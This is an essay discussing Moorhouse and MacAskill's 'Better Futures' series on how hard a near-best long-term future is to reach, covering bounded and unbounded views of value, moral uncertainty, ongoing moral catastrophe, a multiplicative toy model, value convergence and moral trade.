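Counting goods and bads separately favors the smaller, purer future because the ninth and tenth goods add very little, while the first bad has its full effect. This becomes extreme at a larger scale. If a civilization spans all 10^22 reachable stars and one part in 10^22 of it is bad, the goods are worth almost exactly 1, but the bads amount to one star's worth and subtract 0.5, so the future just fails to be mostly great. One part in 10^22 of the world's present wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. If there is no limit to how bad things can get, and each unit of bad subtracts a full 1, that one star's worth of bad cancels the value of the entire civilization.

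Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate counting the more natural method. A forum user, OscarD, disagreed in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an August 2025 summary of their essay, because it is hard to say what we should count. If we count whole lives, a painful hour in a happy life is only part of that life's total. If we count moments, the hour is a bad in its own right, and a universe of happy people who sometimes stub their toes could fail the test. This ambiguity is a serious problem for separate counting, because one part in 10^22 matters so much under that method.

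Joint counting is easygoing, since a future can contain many bads and still be mostly great. But suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly balance a million galaxies of goods. The total value is 0, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises it to 0.5, so a change so small that almost no one would notice it turns a worthless future into a mostly-great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping".

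OscarD proposed getting around it by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. In the example, one more utopia barely changes the average, so the value stays close to 0. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed such a variable-value view, and agreed that it avoids scale tipping. But he pointed out that the view still has to be applied only to the difference humanity makes, and that it would probably favor near-term extinction.

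The problem with extinction affects easygoing views more generally. If the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000, then a one in 10,000 chance of the worst is enough to cancel an otherwise certain best future. A limit on how negative a future's value can be would prevent this, but it also has absurd results. With separate counting and the first formula, a world with 999 units of bad and no good scores −0.999. Adding a trillion more units of bad and one unit of good raises the score to about −0.5.

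Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing, and that those few aren't very plausible. But they are few as a share of the kinds of view the paper lists, and that share is a poor guide to how likely it is that one of them is true, since someone could reasonably be more confident in one kind than in all the others together. Every kind on the list, easygoing or not, also has implications that are hard to accept.

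### The case for an easygoing view

Five months before the essay came out, MacAskill gave one of the best arguments for the other side. In the symposium Tremlett hosted, he described a common-sense utopia that stays in the solar system and ends with the Sun's red giant phase, in about five billion years. If this utopia has less than 10^−22 of all possible value, then it is worse than a gamble with a 1 in 10^22 chance of an ideal society around every reachable star and near-term extinction otherwise. He called this conclusion "wild" and said that no other issue for classical utilitarianism seemed as problematic to him.

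The objection doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. MacAskill also thought it would be problematic to give up common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value on a linear view. Even a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction seems much worse to most people than a guaranteed world of peace, freedom and happiness.

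One response is to distinguish, as we did earlier, hoping for a gamble from choosing it. Moorhouse also drew this distinction in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. It helps with the fear that fussy views will lead people to risk the world on a long shot. But it doesn't help someone who thinks the sure thing is better, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the ranking itself seems wrong. Our reactions to such gambles are poor evidence, as we saw earlier, but for the ranking to be right, our judgment that common-sense utopia contains more than 10^−22 of all possible value would have to be off by an enormous factor.

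The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave a more formal reason to believe that value is bounded. If value is unlimited, some outcomes are worth at least 2, some at least 4, some at least 8, and so on. A gamble that gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has infinite expected value. Any chance of playing it, however small, would then be better than any sure outcome, which violates the continuity condition that the value scale relies on. The usual axioms therefore require value to be bounded if we allow gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

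This doesn't establish where the limit is, and Mogensen noted that value could level off very high up. If the limit were far above the value of 10^22 perfect star systems, the view would be linear in practice and just as fussy. MacAskill replied that people who believe in a limit probably do so because of common-sense intuitions, which put common-sense utopia more than halfway to it. The case for a low limit therefore rests on intuition. Tyler John, another participant, thought a limit at, say, 10^12 people would be "a really weird thing to have written in the stars".

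A low bound would look less arbitrary if it followed from something else we value. The forum user David Manheim asked whether identical lives might add less value than varied ones, in which case a limited number of people could produce most of the possible value. In the earlier example, each copy is worth 1% less than the last, so no number of copies is worth more than 100 originals. But there may be an astronomical number of lives that differ in ways that matter, in which case the bound would still be very high.

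Lukas Gloor gave a simpler reason to be content with common-sense utopia: it would give most people now alive what they want. Many people want long, good lives for themselves and those they love, and don't need a galaxy for that. Gloor allowed that other considerations matter morally too, but didn't want them to swamp the interests of existing people.

This argument becomes much stronger if adding happy people doesn't make the world better, because then leaving the other galaxies empty deprives nobody. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defended this view with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". Mogensen answered with four possible worlds. The numbers are each person's lifetime wellbeing, and a dash means the person never exists.

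| World | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems better than A, because it replaces a miserable life with two good ones. B and C are equally good, because each contains three people, with levels of 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same people and the same total, 9, so a utilitarian should rank D at least as high as C. (Mogensen says that D has the higher total, but a tie is enough.) So D is better than A. But D differs from A only by adding Cara, who is happy, and on St Jules's view adding her can't make the world better.

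St Jules found the example compelling, but took it as a reason to doubt that there is a single ranking of worlds. Gloor replied that the ranking of C and D depends on who already exists and what other options are available. Each answer is consistent, but neither leaves a fixed ranking of futures to put on a scale from 0 to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill's classification doesn't cover such views, so it doesn't refute them.

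It doesn't cover incomparability either. If a civilization devoted to contemplation can't be ranked against one devoted to discovery, as in the earlier example, there might be many futures that no other future beats, and the target would be larger. But this applies mostly to futures that differ in kind. Two contemplative civilizations may still be comparable, and if one fills a billion galaxies while the other stays near the Sun, someone who believes in linear value will say the first is far better.

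St Jules also worries that valuing each additional being less than the last leads to egoism, or to far too much concern for the beings whose moral status is most certain. Suppose we aren't sure whether insects matter. Helping one more person adds much less value if they do, because the world then contains a vast number of beings that count. An uncertain altruist would therefore focus on the possibility that few beings matter, and those few would be the ones most like the altruist.

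### Choosing without knowing which view is right

Most readers will be unsure by this point which view to accept. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem by giving each of three utilitarian views a one-third chance of being correct.

| | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
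| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging the scores of common-sense utopia requires an assumption about how important the step from extinction to the best feasible future is on each view relative to the others. If the step is equally important on all three views, the average is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.533, and common-sense utopia seems to be mostly great. But nothing in the views themselves requires the step to be equally important.

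The same issue came up when Carl Shulman commented on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. He argued that we should focus on possibilities in which a near-best future is easy to reach, because success there brings the whole optimum, while success in the hard cases might only raise the future from 10^−10 of the optimum to 10^−9. MacAskill agreed about cases where a near-best future is easy to reach because people come to see what is good and pursue it, but not about cases where it is easy because value is bounded. In those cases, the comparison is between 100% of the optimum on one theory of value and a billionth of the optimum on another, which aren't amounts of the same thing.

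What we should do can depend on which exchange rate we choose. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The safety-focused option gives a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The scores below follow from the previous table if we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

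| What the three views have in common | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the possible loss of 10,000 on the third view outweighs everything else. The second row scales that view down so that its whole range is 1, and the upside-focused option narrowly wins.

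Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both of these methods because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best future always counts as 1, someone who learned this should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about familiar things. A discovery about galaxies does not seem like a good reason for that change.

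The pairwise method starts from something that two views agree on. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both treat bads as adding up without limit, so we can suppose that they agree on how bad the worst future is. That multiplies every number in the unbounded column by 10,000. The two bounded views seem to agree about good futures, so their numbers stay the same. The upside-focused option then scores ten times as much as the safety-focused one. The weak point is the step from agreeing on every choice between bads to agreeing on how much the bads matter. Two people can rank the same burns in the same order even if one cares far more about pain.

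Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider variance normalization, which rescales the views so that the values they assign to a fixed range of possible outcomes have the same statistical spread. Under their assumptions, the safety-focused option comes out slightly ahead. They draw no strong conclusion about which option is better. But they think that, on both of the methods they find most plausible, more is at stake between extinction and the best future if value is unbounded, so the unbounded view should have extra influence on choices between futures better than extinction.

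With the pairwise method, that influence can be very large. If we use the numbers above and split the remaining probability equally between the two bounded views, the upside-focused option wins whenever the unbounded view has more than about an 8% chance of being right. For someone who has ruled out the view bounded only above, a chance of about one in 30,000 is enough. So a person who adopted a bounded view because they distrusted tiny chances of vast value could find that a tiny chance of being wrong about the bound determines what they ought to do.

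## Could a single moral mistake waste most of a good future?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our society is probably guilty of some terrible wrong that it hasn't noticed. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), it happens on a large scale, and many members of society are responsible for it. American slavery qualifies partly because people who owned no slaves shared responsibility by buying what slaves produced.

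Williams argues partly from history. Nearly every society we know of has tortured prisoners, exploited foreigners or oppressed people for their sex, race or parentage, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans prided themselves on having given up human sacrifice but still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and since ours did not, we are probably not that generation.

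His other argument doesn't depend on history. Suppose we are 95% confident that our prisons aren't a moral catastrophe, 95% confident about our treatment of the world's poor, and so on for 15 independent practices. The chance that we are right about all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one. Williams looks for wrongs comparable to a million victims a year, which are easy to find. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as wrong as killing a million people a year.

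The 46% depends on the errors being independent. If they all came from one faulty way of thinking and always occurred together, the chance that we had made any of them would be only 5%. Williams considers his figure conservative, though, because a full list would have far more than 15 items and some items deserve less than 95% confidence.

He also assumes moral realism. Someone who thinks morality is just the standards of some society can say that past societies look guilty because standards have changed, and that ours will look guilty later for the same reason. Williams rejects this view because it implies that sincere Nazis made no moral mistake. An antirealist who cares about what they would value after ideal reflection cannot avoid his conclusion as easily, since their present values may be very different from the ones they would then hold.

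Playing safe doesn't help much, because we can err in opposite directions. A country may fight too many wars, or it may stand by while tyrants slaughter people it could have rescued. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States tolerated about a million killings a year for decades. If they have no moral status, cultural pressure may have led about a million women a year to derail their lives for no good reason. Williams therefore recommends preparing for errors in general, through faster progress in ethics and science and through laws that are easy to change. As an example of what to avoid, he cites an amendment that Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified, which would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery.

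Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the phrase "moral catastrophe" from Williams but use it to mean any large enough loss of value, whether or not many people share the blame. If a single ruler seized the other galaxies and let them go to waste against everyone else's wishes, that would be a catastrophe in their sense but not in Williams's.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think most moral outlooks should already see the present world as catastrophic. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying every year of easily preventable diseases, conservatives see decadence and falling birth rates, and socialists see alienated workers and extreme inequality. These outlooks can't all be right, and the list leaves out people who are fairly content with the modern world. But the examples suggest that a society can look tolerable to most of its members and still be deeply flawed on whichever view is correct. Moorhouse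 and MacAskill also think the suffering of farmed animals may alone outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

### Mistakes that abundance would not correct

A common-sense utopia has no war and very little animal suffering, but its people could still make a decision that loses most of the achievable value. Often, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view.

Suppose a civilization can support either a billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion short-lived digital beings with 3 each. On the total view, the billion people are worth 100 billion and the trillion beings 3,000 billion, so choosing the people wastes about 97% of what was possible. With a critical level of 5, the people are worth 95 billion, but the digital beings are worth minus 2,000 billion, which is far worse than extinction.

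The treatment of digital minds is just as hard to get right. If people own them like any other software, their lives may be much worse than they could have been, and if deleting one amounts to killing it, vast numbers will be killed. Full rights, including the vote, would prevent this. But if ten billion digital citizens lived alongside ten billion humans and doubled every year, humans would have less than 1% of the votes after seven years. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who would find a future run by AI successors empty, even if those successors reflected deeply and did nothing offensive. Others think a great future has to depart radically from present human values. A civilization could protect digital minds without giving them votes, but that inequality might be unjust.

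Decisions about space may be especially hard to reverse. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep them permanently, and the early rules would determine who controls nearly everything humanity will ever have. A first-come, first-served rule could give most of it to a few people and leave little room for moral diversity. Equal shares with little trade would give galaxies to people who have no use for them or would use them to do harm.

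Some disagreements allow a compromise. A hedonist may want machines that feel nothing but bliss, while an objective-list theorist wants lives full of friendship and knowledge. If both views are linear, giving half the resources to each project achieves about half of the best on either view, which is just enough for a mostly-great future. In the population example, a civilization might also be able to support a hundred billion people with 25 each. That is worth 83% of the best option on the total view, and with a critical level of 5 it is the best of the three. Whether there is a safe option therefore depends on what is feasible as well as on the theories. Equal shares are no longer enough when there are three such views with different ideals, and they fail badly if one project is positively bad according to another view.

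Views that give great weight to suffering are the clearest case. Suppose a society tolerates some suffering out of respect for autonomy, and 1% of its lives are as bad as the rest are good. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads like suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods like happiness. At 10 times, this future scores 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 out of a possible 1, so it is still mostly great. At 1,000 times, it scores about −9. But preventing that suffering might take a government so meddling and risk-averse that it ruins much of what was good, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also count as a possible moral error.

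A society that is liberal in most ways could also lose a great deal by banning the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. On some conservative or religious views, though, permitting these experiences would be the catastrophe.

Discounting the future can do even more damage. Imagine a society in 2100 that gives each year 2% less weight than the year before. It considers a policy that gains 1 unit of value immediately but loses half a unit in every year from 2300 onwards, for a million years. The discounted loss is only about 0.44 units, so the society accepts the policy and gives up about 500,000 undiscounted units to gain 1. (In Moorhouse and MacAskill's version the losses begin in 2250, but the discounted loss would then be about 1.2 units, so the society would reject the policy.) A society that refuses to discount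 may instead ask generation after generation to live modestly for distant descendants, which looks terrible to anyone who thinks we owe more to the people around us.

A society faces the same difficulty in correcting its mistakes. If it keeps the values of the early twenty-first century forever, it gives up everything it might have learned, but it may gradually become worthless if its values change freely.

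Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that eutopia seems closer than it is because we misjudge societies the way we misjudge our own lives. People often think their lives would be almost perfect if they got one more thing, then get it and find something else missing. People in common-sense utopia, however, might never feel that anything was missing, especially if they had engineered their preferences to suit their circumstances.

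### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw could remove most of a future's value. In the model, the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.021.

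With five factors, each is 0.5 on average, but the expected value of the product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. The median future is worth about 0.009, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. To find the share of futures that are mostly great, we need the chance that the product exceeds half of that top value, or 0.239. The chance that a product of five such factors exceeds *x* is

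1 − *x*(1 + *t* + *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 + *t*⁴/24), where *t* = −ln *x*.

For *x* = 0.239 this is about 1.6%, so roughly one future in 64 is mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a best feasible future by the 99.99th percentile, a stricter standard than the 99.9th. Under their definition, the value of the best feasible future rises to 0.64 and the share of mostly-great futures falls to about 0.6%. They suggest calling a view fussy when that share is below about 1%, so whether this model counts as fussy depends on the percentile. A comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. In this model it does, because a perfect future is worth 1, over 50% more than the best feasible one.

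The case for multiplying rests partly on comparisons with ordinary life. Wealth seems to be distributed roughly as if it were a product of many factors, and people who do well on all of them end up hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Similarly, someone with good health, close friends and plenty of money, but severe depression, may be much closer to the median in wellbeing than to the people with the best lives. The comparison is convincing for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but less so for a dull job, which good friends and an absorbing hobby can partly make up for.

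### Changing the assumptions

The cases in the table below still have five factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and differ only in how the factors are related or combined. A mostly-great future is again one with at least half the value of a future at the 99.9th percentile.

| How the factors combine | Expected value | 99.9th percentile | Mostly-great futures |
|---|---|---|---|
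| Multiplied, independent | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Multiplied, perfectly correlated | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Multiplied, but no failure costs more than half | 0.24 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Averaged, independent | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |

In the third row, other goods can partly replace a missing one, so a factor of 0 halves the value instead of reducing it to 0. In the fourth row, they can fully replace it, and most futures are mostly great. The model therefore shows what follows if the important goods can't make up for one another, but it isn't evidence that they can't.

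The pessimistic result also depends on the values assumed for the factors and on how many factors there are. If they averaged 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expected product would be 0.59. Treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely implies that a civilization far richer and better informed than ours is as likely to get an issue almost entirely wrong as almost entirely right, and nobody has good evidence for that. The number of factors is also arbitrary. If we split the treatment of digital minds into legal rights and welfare, we have six factors instead of five. The expected value then halves and the share of mostly-great futures falls to about 1.0%, even though we have only described the same issues in more detail.

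Correlation seems likely because mistakes often have common causes. A civilization with the wrong theory of wellbeing will probably also misjudge how to treat digital minds and how many people there should be. Perfect correlation raises the expected value from 1/32 to 1/6, so MacAskill concludes that it could be better for one decision-maker to settle every issue than for many to settle one each, even if the single decision-maker is somewhat worse on average. If each factor were 10% lower, for example, the expected value would still be about 0.10, more than three times the value with independent factors. MacAskill notes that this conclusion counts against his own preference for spreading power widely, and he urges caution about it because centralized power has a terrible record.

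Power may also end up divided among groups that each make their own mistakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses this possibility to argue that the future needn't be either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, since some groups may use their resources well and others badly. The value of the whole is then an average across groups, even if factors multiply within each one. If a thousand equal groups each drew five independent factors, almost every future would be worth about 0.03, and the 99.9th percentile would be only about 0.037. Because the benchmark is what might feasibly happen, nearly all of these futures would count as mostly great while achieving about 3% of what a perfect one would.

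Carl Shulman pointed out in his comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* that a future that depends on many factors will still be close to worthless if we fix only one of them. MacAskill replied that this is right for a hundred factors but perhaps not for five. With five factors that each average 0.5, perfecting one raises the expected value from 0.031 to 0.063. Perfecting one of a hundred such factors also doubles it, but only from about 8 × 10^−31 to 16 × 10^−31. It is usually better to spread improvements out. Raising all five averages from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an expected value of 0.078, more than perfecting one factor, although the averages rise by the same total amount.

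The model also leaves out every future worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below 0. A published reply to the series calls this a major mistake, since a civilization could easily spread suffering wildlife across the universe, deny digital beings any moral concern or punish wrongdoers far too harshly. When a reader made a similar complaint in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse agreed that the series doesn't discuss negative futures. He said he and MacAskill had set them aside to focus on improving good futures, and didn't think negative futures were very unlikely or worth ignoring. That is a fair reason to narrow the essays, but the omission still affects what the model implies about how to improve the future.

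To include bad futures, it makes sense to let only one factor, the quality of the average life, go negative, and to multiply it by the other four. If several factors could go negative, two negatives would multiply to a positive, as if mistreating digital minds could make up for torturing animals. If quality is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 1, a third of futures are worse than extinction and the expected value halves to about 0.016. If it is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the expected value is 0, and improving any of the other four factors adds nothing on average because it makes good futures better and bad futures worse by the same amount.

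The argument for a single decision-maker also changes once quality can be negative. The expected value is about 0.13 if all five factors are perfectly correlated, so that decision-makers who do well on the other four also produce good lives. But it is −0.13 if those who do best on the other four produce the worst lives.

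## How close to the best would a surviving civilization come on its own?

Even if few possible futures are mostly great, a civilization could still reach one if something steers it there. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), the third essay in MacAskill and Moorhouse's series, gives two examples of steering from flight. Very few ways of arranging metal make a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Wings evolved more than once, without any animal trying to grow them, because natural selection favored creatures that could fly. The toy model of multiplied factors leaves out steering and treats the future as a random draw, and few random draws are mostly great.

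Most people with power might come to pursue whatever is best. A minority might pursue it and bargain with everyone else. Or nobody might pursue it, but other motives might produce the same result.

### Would people come to agree?

The most direct route to a near-best future requires most powerful people to agree about what makes a future good, be right about it, and act on it. Acting on it takes an unusual motive, the desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. People who fight poverty because they care about the poor have this motive only if they would switch to another cause on learning that it mattered more. MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025) that a surprising number of people still expect this kind of agreement. Some of them think that even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of ending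 up near the best.

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so this agreement is weak evidence of what people would want once they had plenty of both. Agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government moved against it. In 1890 its president announced a revelation forbidding the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

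Moral progress might seem more encouraging. Most of the world has turned against slavery, and even dictators now pretend to be democrats. The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, suggests that people become more secular as their countries industrialize, and care more about self-expression as their countries move to a knowledge economy.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, measured how far apart countries' average answers were on 40 values, using 406,185 respondents from the 76 countries that the survey had covered more than once. The averages moved apart on 27 of the values, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. The spread on whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 141%. Between the survey's first and latest figures for each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia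 and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Countries in the same region, however, became more alike.

This is strong evidence against a single worldwide trend toward liberal values, but weaker evidence against eventual agreement. A value that spreads from one country to the next drives national averages apart before it brings them together, and for the values that diverged most, the differences between countries leveled off over the last three waves of the survey. But slow spreading can't explain why Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience.

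Even a real trend might not continue. Liberal values may have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialize early and win major wars, or because they suit an economy that depends on educated workers. Neither cause would matter much once machines did the work. Much progress also came from people who campaigned for their own rights, which chickens and people who will never exist can't do. Digital minds might be able to, but their designers could make them content with whatever they get.

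We also judge the past by values we got from that same history. According to the Forethought essay, a total utilitarian might see decline in some respects. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, over a billion people might now live there. Factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

OscarD, the forum user who objected earlier to counting goods and bads separately, gave two reasons for more hope in a comment on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary. Richer and happier people have more time to think about ethics. And if a few people seek the truth and the rest slowly copy them, even a weak influence could move humanity toward the truth over many generations. Moorhouse replied that the views that spread best may not be the truest. OscarD thought the second reason would still hold if truth and persuasiveness were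 unrelated, and would fail only if false views were systematically more persuasive.

AI could greatly help people reflect. A person might run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each covering millions of years, which should clear up factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people may not act on the results. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Similarly, you might suspect that after ages of reflection you would see no reason to favor your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present.

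People who do reflect may also come to disagree more. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which every view starts at the same point and moves in random directions. The expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so people who reflect for a hundred times as long end up, on average, ten times as far apart. If this model is right, we agree today mainly because nobody has reflected for long.

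The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose each step has length 1. After a million steps, a view will typically be about 1,000 from where it began. But if each step also brings the view 1% closer to some fixed point, it will typically stay within about 7 of that point, however long the walk lasts. So if such a pull exists, even a weak one would keep views fairly close together, though perhaps not close enough to hit a very small target.

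### The problem with and without moral facts

Moral facts could lead people to converge on the same moral views, since people who reason well would tend to discover them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that moral facts make convergence more likely, but think the truth would probably strike most people as alien. Philosophers also disagree about whether believing that something is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If it doesn't, people may learn the moral truth without changing how they act. Even if it does, they may prefer not to learn it, much as some of us avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity.

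If there are no moral facts, and the best future is whatever a person would want after reflection, people would more readily be motivated to pursue it but less likely to agree on it, since two people could reflect ideally and still want different things. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which of an enormous range of possible experiences is best, and on what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently. People also have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust intuition over simplicity and how far to let reflection change them. The Forethought essay argues that, on this view, shared human preferences are extremely unlikely to lead two people to the same goal out of so many possible ones.

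A realist can reply that the truth won't seem alien to someone who understands the arguments for it. Perhaps the value of a good experience is also part of how it feels, an idea close to Rawlette's account of pleasure. If so, anyone who had the experience, human or machine, would tend to recognize its value. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this but think nobody should be confident of it.

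Some antirealists expect that, after reflection, they would want other people to get whatever those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to a six-year-old who is sure of staying best friends with a classmate forever. A better reply is that precise agreement matters so much only on fussy views. Someone who would still be content with a wide range of futures after reflection doesn't need everyone else to choose the same kind of experience.

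The essay argues that someone unsure whether values will converge should act mostly as though convergence is possible, because they could do more good if it is. Suppose values don't converge, you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. Seizing a hundred times as much power would raise that only to a millionth. If values do converge, the future might already be worth 10% of the best, and MacAskill thinks a life's work could improve on that by more than one part in a million.

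### Other motives that might lead to the same place

Humanity has grown vastly richer, although few people set out to enrich it. People looking after themselves might make the future great in the same way if everyone came to want the same highly valuable experiences, and if the value of the world were just the sum of those experiences. But self-interested people would have no reason to create billions of happy strangers, and they could have a reason to create miserable digital servants. The best experiences may also be ones that no human could have while remaining human.

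A more promising argument is about what people do with money they don't need. Suppose someone spends *x* on themselves and *y* on others, and values the result at 20√*x* + *y*. They will spend their first 100 units on themselves and give away the rest, because after that they value another unit more if it goes to others. With 200 units they give half, and with a million they give 99.99%. If advanced AI made people millions of times richer, most of the world's resources could end up going to altruistic ends even if people were only weakly altruistic.

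However, it follows only that most resources will go to whatever people never get enough of, which may not be altruism. Someone might want galaxies as collector's items, or another thousand years of bliss, or a larger art installation than their rival's. Today's billionaires are some evidence of how people use great wealth. They hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that yield. This figure may understate their generosity, because they probably reinvest most of their income. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put giving at perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend.

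In a 2013 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that selection favors patience, not selfishness. People who care about the distant future save more, so they own a growing share of the world. If they start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 5% a year while everyone else's grows at 3%, they will own about 6% after a century and over 99% after five. Christiano expected that people's wishes for the distant future would resemble their stated moral views, and that those views would still be reasonably alike after reflection.

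But a fanatic can be patient too, and so can an egoist who expects to live forever. Patient people may also gain wealth too slowly. If people make the most important decisions within thirty years, the patient will own less than 2% of the wealth by then in this example. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticizes Christiano's argument and explains that the better we expect the future to be, the more important it is to prevent extinction. If we shouldn't expect it to be good, preventing astronomical amounts of suffering becomes relatively more important.

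### Trade between people who disagree

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely way to reach a near-best future is for some people to pursue what is best and trade with the rest. In a moral trade, parties with different values make an exchange that each thinks improves the world. For example, if Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob might agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering.

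Suppose 99% of people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while 1% are total utilitarians who hold a linear view. With equal shares and no trade, the utilitarians get 200 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, so the future is worth only about 1% of the best by their standards if they see little value in what the others do. Now suppose the majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take everything else. The majority still gets nearly all it wanted, because one galaxy has more than enough room for a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians get all but one part in 20 billion of what they wanted. The utilitarians would have to give something in return, but they could offer a lot, such as wealth that the majority can enjoy immediately.

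Groups that differ in their patience or their attitude to risk could make similar bargains. Advanced AI might also make it easier to find trades and write contracts that nobody can break.

Sometimes the same resources can serve two groups with different values. If a hedonist and an objective-list theorist split a galaxy, each gets half of what the whole could have provided. But a society whose members are both blissful and wise might achieve, say, 90% of the best on either view, and both would prefer it to the split. The Forethought essay calls this kind of outcome a hybrid good.

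Two linear views usually have less to gain from trade. Neither side ever has enough, so giving up a galaxy is always a loss. A hybrid good helps only if it achieves more by each side's standards than that side could achieve with its own share. If each view's best use of a galaxy is very specific and far better than anything else, a compromise might achieve only a thousandth of the best on either view, and both sides would rather keep their halves. Similar values can even make trade harder, as two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

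On a linear view, then, the outcome depends heavily on how much the view's supporters own before any trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would be about 1% of those competing for distant galaxies, and they may not agree with one another.

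Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out such threats as harmfully as possible and the rest goes to the best uses. If bads count as much as goods, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bads count 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. If they count 10 times as much, the top of MacAskill's range, the future would no longer be mostly great if threats used more than about 4.5% of resources, and it would be worse than extinction above about 9%.

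Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others and could lose most of what they own to people who do. Current laws against extortion mostly cover threats of crime or serious harm, and groups with different values might not agree on a broader rule.

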